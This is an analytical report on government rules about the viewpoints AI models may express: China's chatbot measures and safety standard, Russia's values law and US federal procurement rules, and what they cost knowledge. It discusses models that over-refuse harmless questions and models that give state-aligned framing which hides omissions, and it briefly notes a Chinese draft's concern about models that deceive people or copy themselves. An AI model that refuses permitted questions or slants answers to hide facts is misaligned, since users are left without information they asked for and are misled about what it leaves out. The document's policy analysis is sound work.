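# Government rules on the viewpoints AI may express, and their cost to knowledge

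## What these rules are and how they reach a model's answers

Ideological mandates for artificial intelligence are government rules on the values, opinions or official accounts that AI systems may express in their answers. China has required public chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values" since August 2023. Russia passed a law in July 2026 that offers state backing to developers whose models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The US federal government sets no such rule for the private market, but President Trump has ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and then composes its own answers. Many people now use one instead of an encyclopedia or a search engine, so a rule on its answers affects what they come to believe.

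Liu Xiaobo called for political reform and an end to single-party rule in China, went to prison, and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones about Liu and many other political subjects. One Chinese model described him as "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the differences they observed, and models invent things for other reasons too. Still, an accurate answer about Liu exposes a Chinese company to a legal risk that an American company does not face.

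### The kinds of mandate

An *ideological mandate* is a government requirement that AI outputs reflect specified values, avoid specified viewpoints, or be ideologically neutral.

A *doctrine rule* requires outputs to uphold an official set of values or claims. Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) begins with one, the duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values. A *viewpoint ban* forbids outputs that express or convey a named position or body of information. The same article contains several, including bans on inciting separatism and on harming the nation's image. A *neutrality rule* requires outputs to favour no side, and the government that issues the rule decides what counts as a side. The main example is Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025). It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools"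 but names one dogma that models must not favour, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which comes close to a viewpoint ban.

Most rules on AI content do not mandate an ideology. Nearly every state bans fraud and child sexual abuse material, whatever political opinion the content serves. Much Chinese enforcement is of this kind. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, lists cases the regulator publicised, including websites with sexually explicit AI characters and accounts that cloned the faces and voices of public figures.

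Governments often put both sorts of rule in one list. An appendix to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks that a company must guard against. They include subversion of state power and harm to the national image, along with age discrimination, defamation and the leaking of trade secrets. A company that builds one filter for the whole list combines censorship with consumer protection. Some entries could be either sort of rule. A ban on "false and harmful information" is an ordinary ban where an independent court can establish what is false, but much closer to a doctrine rule where the government's own account decides it.

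Developers also make choices that no government asked for. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, recount how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his own model, Grok, whose tone then quickly shifted. Ball and Hackemann worry about both companies and states because they use the same techniques. The two should still be considered separately, because a user who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to a competitor, whereas a state can bind all the competitors at once. A developer's private choice may nevertheless do just as much damage to a particular model's accuracy.

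### How governments make companies comply

A government's strongest means of control is deciding whether a service may operate. In China, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Pan and Xu treat this as a requirement for government approval before release. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules and take technical measures against a foreign one. The Measures exempt companies and universities that build models without offering them to the mainland public, but a company that plans a public release has to consider the requirements from the start of training.

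A *procurement condition* binds a company only in what it sells to the government. Trump's order imposes such a condition by requiring agencies to write its principles into their contracts. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking them pays the cost of removing the system. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that the Defense Department had issued its own guidance to support the policy. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, adopted a clause that autumn that is worded more mildly than the order. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model for factual accuracy, while the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend use at any time.

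The vendor can in principle sell everyone else a different version, but whether it does depends on what a second version costs. Ball and Hackemann argue that developers facing strict rules in one country may apply them to all users, because separate fine-tuning for each region is expensive. The same reasoning could apply to a very large government customer, but less strongly where a few lines of instructions satisfy the contract.

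Russia's law falls between a licence and a procurement condition. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, describe it as a bargain in which a developer that meets tests of Russian ownership, data storage and moral values can earn the status of a "sovereign" or "national" model, and with it state support and perhaps a protected market. The government may then require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). The provisions on these statuses take effect in March 2027. At the start of October 2026 the government had still not adopted a procedure for assessing a model's values, although officials planned to turn the official list of values into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

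Officials can also pressure companies informally, without any rule on AI. As Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about their chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "specifically regarding antisemitism". The Jerusalem Post reported that he objected that the chatbots had ranked Trump last. Bailey relied on his power to protect consumers from fraud and false advertising, applying an ordinary ban to what is largely a matter of opinion. Such pressure is hard to study because there is no published standard for a company to meet, and a company can give way without telling anyone.

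### From the training data to the answer on the screen

A government applies its rules to the company that develops a model because it cannot write the model's answers one by one. The company then has to turn phrases like "national image" into engineering decisions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, call developers a new kind of intermediary in political control. They expect developers to withhold more than the rules require, because companies risk punishment for letting forbidden content through but usually not for withholding too much. A company can make these engineering decisions at several points.

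*Pre-training* is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Rules on data have the most effect at this stage because the model gains most of its factual knowledge here. The Chinese standard tells companies to sample each prospective source, reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", sample again after collection, and filter all the data before training. The threshold applies to whole sources, so if 6 in every 100 items in a news archive offend, the company rejects the other 94 as well. A companion draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), covers only training data.

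States can add text to training data as well as remove it. Ball and Hackemann cite a "mainstream values corpus" from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, intended for training Chinese models. They also point out that a model cannot produce information absent from pre-training unless someone supplies it later. Changing the pre-training data later means retraining the model from scratch, which only rich developers can afford and none will do just to follow a recent directive. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

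In *post-training*, the later stage, the developer shapes the model's behaviour. People write or rate sample answers, or a model judges answers against the developer's list of principles. Further training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rule can affect this stage through who the raters are and how they are instructed, through the principles, or through a set of questions that the model is trained to decline. The Chinese standard covers all three. Raters must be trained in the relevant laws, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of the 31 listed risks. The company must also keep at least 500 test questions that the model has to refuse.

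It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, covering China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". This second list limits the overshooting that Liu and colleagues expect, but it also pushes the model toward *state-aligned framing*, a fluent answer that presents the government's official account without saying that anything is left out. The model has little else to offer where the standard rules out both an unflattering answer and a *refusal*, which openly declines to address the question. For example, when Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

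Post-training changes the weights less deeply than pre-training does, so the facts may still be there. Ball and Hackemann note that more training or a cleverly worded request can often bring them out.

The remaining controls don't change the weights. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It is easy to change, and Ball and Hackemann trace Grok's shifts to it. Trump's order requires vendors to be open about ideological judgments, which they can do by disclosing the system prompt or other documents, such as specifications and evaluations. The prompt alone would reveal deliberate instructions but not a slant that came from the training data.

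*Filters* are separate programs that check the user's question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. The Chinese standard requires companies to check questions and to suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Presumably the model was able to write the answer, and a filter removed it after it had been displayed.

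Finally, many services let a model search the web and read pages before it answers, which is called *retrieval*. A government can then influence the answers by censoring search results, without changing the model. Pan and Xu describe Baidu as a censored search engine, and a chatbot that relied on Baidu's results would inherit its omissions. Retrieval can also give a model facts that its developer had filtered out of the training data.

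### Why some restrictions travel

Whom a restriction affects depends on where the company installs it. A filter on the company's own servers affects only that service. Post-training changes the model's weights, which the developer of an *open-weight model* publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. According to Liu and colleagues, restrictions in the weights carry over to every copy and later adaptation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another route, distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers and may pass on the older model's restrictions.

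Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the Russian companies Yandex, T-Bank and MTS built models on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models therefore started with whatever Alibaba trained into Qwen to satisfy Chinese regulators, and they may soon face a test of Russian values. Publishing a model's weights spreads its restrictions, but it also lets anyone, including the Russian companies, remove them by retraining the model. The Chinese standard also requires models that run on a phone or computer to include a keyword filter that updates whenever the device goes online, but someone who runs the weights with their own software can leave the filter out.

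Testing a model through the company's app measures all the layers together, while testing downloaded weights measures only the effects of training. The downloaded model may be much more forthcoming than the app, or just as restricted.

### What would count as a cost to knowledge

An *epistemic cost* is a loss of true belief, or of the ability to find and correct error. The loss can affect the models, the public that uses them, or research. It should be measured against what would have happened without the rule, since unregulated models also make mistakes and lean to one side. Trump's order is based on the claim that developers' ideology had already damaged accuracy, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images. A rule that only removed such distortions would bring a gain.

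The best evidence of how a restriction affects a model's reliability would come from comparing two versions of the model that differ only in the restriction, tested both on subjects the rule addresses and on subjects it does not. An effect on subjects the rule does not address is a *spillover*. Comparing Chinese models with American ones is much easier, but Liu and colleagues warn that a model's origin reflects training data, design and the developer's other choices as well as regulation. A gap between the two groups is therefore not enough by itself to show what caused it.

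Tests of models alone cannot show how these rules affect what the public knows. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to a restricted or an unrestricted system and later measure what they believe, preferably while leaving them free to look things up elsewhere. Counting refusals is a poor substitute, because someone who is refused an answer at least learns that something is missing, while someone who reads state-aligned framing may not. Outsiders also have little access to chatbot refusals, because only the user sees them, whereas researchers can find and count the posts that a social network deletes.

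The harm to research is the hardest to observe, because much of it consists of work that nobody did. Evidence might include a fall in publications on a subject after a rule took effect, compared with the same subject in countries without the rule, or an error that survived at home long after scientists abroad had corrected it. Such evidence takes decades to appear, and the oldest of these AI rules dates from 2023, so evidence of long-run effects has to come from earlier cases in which a state enforced a scientific doctrine, above all Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics with the state's backing.

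## The case for requiring AI to uphold national values

Chinese officials justify control over what chatbots express by appealing to *ideological security*, which they treat as part of national security. Tang Aijun, a professor at the Communist Party's school for senior officials, explained the idea in a 2019 essay, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The English version appears in *Ideological Security as National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

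Tang defines a country as ideologically secure when its dominant ideology is fairly safe from threats at home and abroad and the state can keep it that way. Tang measures this by whether the ideology guides and unites other currents of opinion, whether most people identify with it, and whether the rulers fully control the institutions that spread it. Tang adds that judging ideas true or false is not enough to determine whether an ideology is secure. An accurate answer from a chatbot could therefore still count as a threat.

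The argument about social stability starts from China's rapid change. As a society modernises, its people divide by class, interest and outlook, and Tang thinks too much division leads to conflict and eventually disintegration. Shared values counter that division and give the political system legitimacy, which Tang, borrowing from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, describes as the belief that a society's existing institutions are the most suitable ones for it. On this view, a government that lets shared values erode is neglecting public safety.

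Chatbots make the concern about national values more pressing because so many people use them and they produce text so easily. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. In the introduction, Cowhig reports that more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by mid-2026, and summarises a fear that networks of AI accounts could pass for human and argue persuasively on an industrial scale, threatening the Party's leadership. That fear is a good reason to expose fake accounts, but a weaker reason to control what an openly labelled chatbot tells someone who asks it a question.

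### Foreign models and foreign values

The argument most specific to AI concerns training data. In *Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era* (2024), Li Dong, an engineer at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a model's political leanings come mainly from the text it was trained on. By Li's figures, English made up more than 92.6 percent of the training text of ChatGPT and similar foreign models, and Chinese less than 0.1 percent. Li argues that the companies that selected this text inevitably applied Western values, and that Chinese people who chat with such a model, even in Chinese, gradually absorb those values and may come to doubt or reject Chinese culture. Li worries most about young people, and about the spread of "universal values" and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine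 its own.

Other Chinese scholars stress how hard the influence is to notice. Yang Xiaotong (2025), in an article on generative AI and ideology, writes that models transmit the values of a particular culture while appearing technically neutral. Li Jiahong, Huang and Gu (2024), of the National University of Defense Technology, argue in *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing* that ChatGPT makes the transfer of values harder to notice and then fixes those values in place. In CSIS's *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University write that whoever sets a model's inputs and output preferences holds "discursive power", or influence over the terms in which people discuss things.

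Training data and developers' choices do affect what a model tells people, and Trump's order on AI procurement rests on the same premise. The evidence for the harm is weaker. Li's percentages come from a March 2024 newspaper article and may not describe current models. Li also reports no test of whether Chinese users of ChatGPT changed their minds.

The worry about too little Chinese training text justifies building a free collection of it much better than it justifies political review. Li proposes both. Anyone could use the planned national *corpus*, or body of training text, free of charge under an open licence. It would draw on sources such as a state-backed archive with more than 13.8 million records from Chinese journals, giving developers everywhere more Chinese material and taking nothing away from them. But Li also wants political standards to be a hard constraint on what enters the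 corpus, with extra review of old books, yearbooks and local histories, and wants officials to check the viewpoints in other Chinese corpora against it.

China makes a version of this argument on behalf of all states. Wang (2026) collects the official language in a critical account, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, calls for "respecting other countries' sovereignty" and obeying their laws, and a 2025 action plan supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". If every state has the right to require AI to uphold its values, then China's own exports are open to the same complaint as ChatGPT. Ugandans, for example, could object to a chatbot in their country, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that Wang says repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened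 criticism of Uganda's government.

### Whose stability the rules protect

Critics object that "stability" in these texts means the stability of the Communist Party's rule. The official sources largely support this reading. Tang writes that within society, ideological security primarily concerns the ideology of the ruling class. In a speech to the Politburo in November 2025, Xi warned that a party that fails "the test posed by the Internet" will also fail "the test of remaining in power over the long term". Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, quoted the speech a year later in a Party journal, translated in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026). *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) similarly finds that ChatGPT's success raised Chinese concerns about regime security, and that the government responded with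 regulation.

Sample test questions for developers are further evidence of this. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), one set came partly from a body central to drafting the national standard, and its sellers marketed it as a supplement to that standard. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and lists efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". The Uyghur example is hard to reconcile with the argument from culture, since the Uyghurs are one of China's own peoples and protecting Chinese cultures from foreign influence is no reason to restrict theirs.

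Defenders of the official view reply that the Party's security and the people's security can't be separated. Tang calls the people's security the aim of national security, and political security its "fundamental principle". On this view, orderly development depends on a stable state, so the people would also suffer if the state fell apart. Chen also names a better life for the people as the ultimate goal of innovation. Tang even says that the rulers' opinion alone can't settle whether the ideology is secure, because one of the three measures of its security is whether most people identify with it.

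This last point gives the reply substance because it ties the Party's claim to something that could turn out to be false. But the claim is hard to check. Where the press, social networks and chatbots all have to avoid certain criticisms, public agreement is poor evidence of what people would think if they heard them. The reply is most convincing for content that hurts people whatever their politics. Li cites a 2023 case in which police in Gansu province caught someone using ChatGPT to invent false news and spread it widely. An ordinary ban on fabricated news would cover that case without any duty to uphold official values. The ban on harming the nation's image benefits the government much more clearly than it benefits anyone else.

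### From the Interim Measures to permission to launch

China regulated the values that algorithms promote before it regulated chatbots. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), a 2022 provision required automated recommendations to "actively spread positive energy", and guidance from January 2023 called for the "correct political direction". Seven government departments then issued its chatbot rules, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

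Article 4 of the Chinese central government's rules requires companies to uphold the Core Socialist Values, keep out banned content, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect individuals' rights. It also requires them to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, but it has no rule for cases in which an accurate answer would harm the nation's image. Article 9 makes the company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model writes, including sentences that no employee wrote or saw. If illegal content gets through, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

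The April 2023 draft of the Measures would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final version requires an assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define either phrase, and the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that discusses the news would find it hard to argue that the chatbot has neither.

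Article 21 refers to existing laws for penalties, above all the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. A violation that amounts to a crime leads to prosecution.

A company begins by testing its own model. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document written by the Standardization Administration of China to support the Measures, the company must assess itself against every provision and explain each failure. If it does the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager responsible for legality all sign the report, so named people are accountable for the results. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to a May 2024 draft, lists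 three documents that the company sends to the authorities with its application: the rules for the people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords, and the test questions. Companies may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had.

The authorities then get access to the model before its release and run their own tests, which may differ from the company's. According to Euronews (2024), one Chinese company told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting". A company that can't tell which answer caused the failure has more incentive to restrict too much. Provincial offices of the CAC also often want higher scores than the written rules require, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase recommends at least 5,000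 to 10,000 test questions, while the draft set a minimum of 2,000.

### The national standard

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard with the 31 risks, is the successor to TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so the law does not directly require anyone to follow it, but officials can use it when they decide on filings. The Standardization Administration of China put the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for answers in the main text, and most of the other numbers in an appendix "for reference".

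The new standard omits two rules from TC260-003. One barred companies from training on any information that China's cybersecurity rules block. The other required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that had been through filing, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3. TC260-003 also told companies to watch for long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. Bit Wise found that the 2024 draft had already removed that passage, leaving a document mainly about content.

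The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, a heading that covers pornography and terrorism as well as subversion and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply only to services with special safety needs, such as those providing medical information.

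The company first checks its training data. It rejects sources with too much forbidden content and filters the rest. People then inspect a sample of at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Finally, software checks at least 10 percent of all the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.

The *keyword library*, a list of words that the company's filters look for, must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week. It only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each violation of the Core Socialist Values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500 or more. The general test bank of 2,000 questions covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each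 of the others. Companies have to update the questions every month, so that the tests can reflect the news and changes in censorship.

### What a company may get wrong

Consider a company with the smallest collections that the standard recommends: 2,000 general test questions, 500 questions that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer. It doesn't have to run all of them. With the smallest permitted samples, its limits are these:

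| Test | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, people check the answers | 1,000 | at least 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| General questions, software checks the answers | 1,000 | at least 90% free of the 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

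The company must pass every test, and a high score on one does not make up for a low score on another.

Without the last test, the simplest way to comply would be to build a model that refuses everything. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so this model would score 1,000 out of 1,000 on the general questions and 300 out of 300 on the questions it should refuse. It would fail only the last test, because it would refuse all 300 harmless questions when the limit is 15.

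The limit also rules out less absurd designs. Suppose the company's filter blocks every question that mentions Xinjiang, and 24 of the 300 harmless questions concern the region's food, geography or customs. The model refuses 8 percent of the sample and fails. The company now needs a filter that distinguishes questions about Xinjiang's climate from questions about its internment camps, which takes far more work than blocking a word. If the company loosens the filter carelessly, the model may answer more than 15 of the forbidden questions and fail the other test instead.

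To pass reliably, a model needs a long-run refusal rate below 5 percent on harmless questions. If the regulator asks 300 new ones, a model with a long-run rate of 5 percent will refuse more than 15, and so fail, about 43 percent of the time. At a long-run rate of 3 percent, the risk of failing falls to about 2 percent. Chance also affects results on the questions a model should refuse, which may be one reason NetEase advises companies to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent there.

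This limit is the standard's best feature for public knowledge because it discourages refusals. But it only measures whether the model answers, so answers with state-aligned framing still pass.

The standard treats accuracy much more loosely. "False and harmful information" is one of the 31 risks, but the standard sets no separate pass mark for accuracy. An assessor only checks that the company has taken technical measures to improve accuracy, which the standard describes as conforming to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". It gives no guidance for cases where the two disagree. The rules for labelling data show the same priorities. If a spot check of ordinary labelled data finds a mistake, the company relabels the batch, but it has to discard the whole batch if the check finds illegal content.

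It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for less control over training data and suggested more restrictions on outputs instead, which would leave more of the facts in the models. But the final standard kept the data thresholds of TC260-003.

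### Enforcement up to late 2026

According to CAC totals cited in Zhuang's article, the regulator ran more than 60 special operations between 2021 and 2025, removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts. These figures cover the whole Chinese internet, and most of the period came before the rules on chatbots.

A campaign aimed at AI had removed more than 5.61 million items by September 2026, according to Xinhua. Officials had also acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The stated targets were fabricated information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, and harm to minors. Of these, only fabricated information might be openly political. The regulator also said that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and outputs, and that app stores were rechecking their existing apps.

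The campaign totals are a poor measure of political control over chatbots. A company applies most of that control before it releases its model, and a count of deleted posts cannot include answers the model never gives.

The legal basis has also become firmer. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its new Article 20, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the state supports AI research and training-data resources while strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Zou Xuegeng, the Chinese law professor whose commentary Cowhig translated, thinks the article writes into statute the principle, set out in earlier regulations, that development and security deserve equal weight. Article 20 names no values. The practical change may come from the higher penalties that Wang notes elsewhere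 in the amendments, since Article 21 of the Interim Measures relies on the Cybersecurity Law for its punishments.

The state is also supplying text for companies to train on. People's Daily Online (2026) described such text as the "fuel" of large models in its report on a June 2026 working meeting of the alliance behind the "mainstream values corpus". In September the Cybersecurity Association of China released version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which TMTPost (2026) put at 120 gigabytes, or roughly 40 billion Chinese characters if all of it were plain text. Leading models train on trillions of words, so this corpus can't replace the rest of their data, though a developer could give it extra weight or use it late in training. China Media Project reported that the CAC has also introduced its own language model, based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

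Some officials want to do more than remove bad content. The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* quotes Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, who called on authorities to "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" so that technology helps spread the Core Socialist Values. The standard's tests can show that a model avoided 31 kinds of content, but they don't measure whether it promotes a value.

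### Russia's rule on traditional values

Russia has also written values into a binding law on AI, but a developer that ignores the values test can still release its model and loses only the advantages of official status. In China, a company that fails the government's tests cannot open a public service.

China's experience suggests that the planned Russian benchmark will take a lot of work. Officials will have to turn each traditional value into questions and decide which answers pass. They will also need an equivalent of China's bank of harmless questions, because if the benchmark only penalises wrong answers, a developer could protect its status by training the model to avoid discussing the family, religion and Russian history altogether.

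## The case for buying only neutral and truthful AI

President Trump defends the American rule as a matter of product quality, while Chinese and Russian officials defend theirs as protection for national values. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, Trump argues that Americans of all ages will use AI to learn and find information, so they need reliable answers. He says developers can distort those answers by building "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model. Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to private customers, but thinks it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

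### The Gemini images

Trump's main example in the order is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Trump doesn't name the company, but the description matches Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew many historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and they shared the pictures widely. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that month. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

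According to Trump, the developer had trained the model to put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google's account partly supports this. An adjustment the company made for social reasons did produce false pictures, though Google said the adjustment had been applied too broadly, not that it had decided to give up accuracy. The difference matters little to an agency that has to use the pictures, because they are false either way.

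Google also acted within weeks under public ridicule, seventeen months before Trump signed the order, which makes a government rule look less necessary. The administration can reasonably reply that anyone can spot an inaccurate picture of a Viking, but a slanted summary of a policy debate looks much like a fair one, so its readers may never complain.

Trump gives two more examples. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Another answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Anyone can check for unequal treatment by sending the same request twice and changing only the race. Most people would find the apocalypse answer absurd, but no historical record or experiment could show it to be false, so a rule on accuracy would not cover it.

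These examples show that developers' choices sometimes distort what a model produces. Finding out how often this happens would require measuring political lean across many models and questions.

### What a buyer may ask for

Governments write specifications for almost everything they buy, and a specification for accuracy is easy to defend. Requiring neutrality is also practical, because civil servants work for presidents of both parties, and a model that volunteers one party's opinions is a poor tool under either. A chatbot on an agency's website also answers the public in the government's name. A company that dislikes these requirements can turn down the contract and keep selling to everyone else.

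The argument is stronger for rules about the product the government receives than for rules about how a company makes it. Developers usually train one model and sell it to many customers, so a contract that controls training also affects customers who had no part in it, and the constitutional objections then become serious. A condition on the system prompt of the government's own version doesn't affect other customers.

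The order contains two requirements, which Trump calls the "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

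Under that exception, a speechwriter at an agency can still ask for an argument for one side. A developer can also comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so the neutrality rule is partly a disclosure rule. Trump told officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights.

Trump's order would be easier to defend if it had not named DEI as a dogma. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which the truth-seeking principle already forbids. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. If an agency asks a model why mortgage lenders reject some groups of applicants more often than others, a truthful answer might have to discuss research on systemic racism. Trump doesn't explain how to distinguish discussing a concept from incorporating it. The order names no dogma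 of the political right, and a later president could use the same purchasing power to target one of those instead.

A vendor that breaks the contract gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. It owes the cost of decommissioning the system only if the agency then terminates the contract. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

### What vendors have to show

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 120 days to turn the order into instructions. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The omission doesn't legally protect a vendor, because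 the order still names DEI, but it brought the instructions closer to a general rule on neutrality.

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

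Large developers already publish much of this. None of it has to include a test of political lean, so a vendor could supply all four items and still leave the agency with little idea whether the model was neutral.

An agency that wants more can ask how training affected factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling conflicting evidence, and which outputs the filters block. It can also request the results of bias tests, such as Vought's example of paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax, then the best case against it, and compare the answers.

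M-26-04 sets no pass mark for any of these tests. American vendors know which documents to hand over but not how neutral their models have to be, whereas the Chinese standard specifies how many questions a model will face and what share of its answers must be acceptable. The lack of a pass mark follows from Trump's instruction to avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors take different approaches, but it also lets two agencies reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

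The memo connects the American rule with the Chinese one by letting agencies ask about any changes made to comply with regulation from a government other than the US federal government. If a product were built on Qwen, for example, an agency could ask what Alibaba had changed to satisfy Chinese regulators, although a reseller might not know. Taken literally, the wording also covers changes made for the European Union or an American state.

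Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and create a way for employees to report outputs that break the principles. Where practicable, agencies should add the new terms to an existing contract before using any option to extend it. The requirements don't apply to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, or to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems too. Agencies can also take a model's purpose into account. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

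Image generators fall outside the order's definition of a language model, which covers models that produce "natural-language responses". For image tools, agencies only have to use the memo to guide which documents they request, and only where practicable. The best-known evidence for the order therefore comes from images, which its main requirement does not directly cover.

Agencies must also identify which requirements are material to payment, so they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that corrects a bad answer when the agency points it out should be safe from termination. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

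### The purchasing agency's first drafts

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its standard terms affect much of the federal market. It first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and published another on 6 March.

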